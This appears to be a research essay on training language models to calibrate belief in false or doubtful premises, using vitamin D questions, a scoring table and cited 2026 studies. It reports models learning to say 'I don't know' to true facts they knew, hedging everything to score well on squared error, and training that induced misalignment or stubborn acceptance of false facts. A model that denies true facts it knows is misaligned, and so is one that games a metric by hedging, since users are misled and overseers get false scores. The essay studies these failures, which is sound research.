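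Suitable replies to the vitamin D questions might be:

- **Rickets:** "It helps the body absorb calcium, which growing bones need to harden."
- **Rats:** "A large dose raises the calcium in their blood to a level that damages the heart and kidneys."
- **Respiratory infections:** "It's not clear that it does. Trials have disagreed, and any benefit is probably small."
- **Scurvy:** "It doesn't. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C."

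The next table scores four imaginary models on these questions. The last column shows how often the more plausible premise got the higher r, across all pairs of premises that differ in plausibility. A tie counts as half.

| Model | Average squared error | Average loss with a penalty of 0.2 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every premise | 0.31 | 0.31 | 50% |
| Treats every premise as open | 0.19 | 0.19 | 50% |
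| Gets everything right except the rats, which it firmly denies | 0.25 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Matches every target | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The model that hedges everything has a smaller squared error than the one that gets three of the four questions right. Squared error is still a reasonable training reward, because a model can always reduce it by moving closer to the target. But a test that reported only squared error could make a model that hedges everything look good, so it should also report the order of the pairs.

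All eight questions should go in the same set, either training or test. In a smaller experiment on capitals, languages and currencies, Wagner followed a similar rule, keeping the question form fixed and putting each group of related items entirely in one set.

A model that did well on held-out topics probably wouldn't have learned new facts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using graders that knew the right answers. The graders' knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. The proposed training would mostly teach a model to use what it already knows about premises, and wouldn't help much with misconceptions the model shares.

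### Who decides how plausible a premise is?

Using another language model to rate plausibility would take little effort, but its mistakes could affect answers to questions outside the training set. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, the 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict grading model rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly in questions not used for training, such as Yugoslavia's. When the researchers blocked that phrase, it could still name nearly all of them.

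The problem didn't show up in its accuracy or overall refusal rate. A majority vote of five graders didn't prevent it either, because the graders doubted the same answers. If a grader were similarly suspicious of surprising facts about vitamins, a model might learn to deny a whole class of true premises. Human experts should therefore set the targets, and developers should report wrong denials for each type of premise as well as overall.

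Experts disagree too. If their estimates for vitamin D and respiratory infections ran from 30% to 60%, the reward could count any r in that range as correct. Each estimate should have a date and a list of the evidence behind it, so that others can dispute it and the developer can update it. Disputes about values, such as whether abortion is wrong, should be left out of this training because they have no probability for experts to estimate.

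One serious objection is that this gives a small panel influence over which claims millions of people hear described as doubtful. But a model trained without such a panel still treats some claims as doubtful, based on its training text and its graders' habits, and nobody can inspect the reasons. People can at least criticize the panel's published estimates.

Wrong estimates could do further harm. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on claims that contradict its beliefs can induce misalignment, meaning behavior its developers don't want. The paper points out that a true update that contradicts the model's beliefs looks the same to the model as a falsehood. So even correct targets carry some risk. Where a model strongly disagrees with the experts, a developer should recheck the estimate, and might do better to supply the evidence in the prompt than to train the model to accept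 the conclusion.

### Fiction and hypotheticals

Someone who asks for a story in which vitamin D cures scurvy hasn't claimed that it does, so a correction would be out of place. The same goes for "Suppose vitamin D prevented scurvy. What would sailors have eaten?" A good reply can be firm that they would have eaten oily fish, because it covers only what follows from the assumption. The conditional answers that Tong and colleagues rewarded are similar, because they state the unknown fact as a condition.

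Training should therefore include false premises in clearly marked stories and hypotheticals, and reward the model for going along with them. It is difficult to keep this behavior from spreading to other contexts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept false facts placed inside a special tag. When users pushed back, the trained models held on to the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The training also weakened the models' internal signs of falsehood for false statements outside the tag.

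A request for a factual article or a report with citations should not count as fiction, even if it asks for only one side, because readers may take the result as true. When the request is for actual fiction, a follow-up question can test whether the model keeps the story separate from fact. For example, after a story about sailors who cure scurvy with vitamin D, the user could ask whether that would work, and the model should be rewarded only if it firmly says no.
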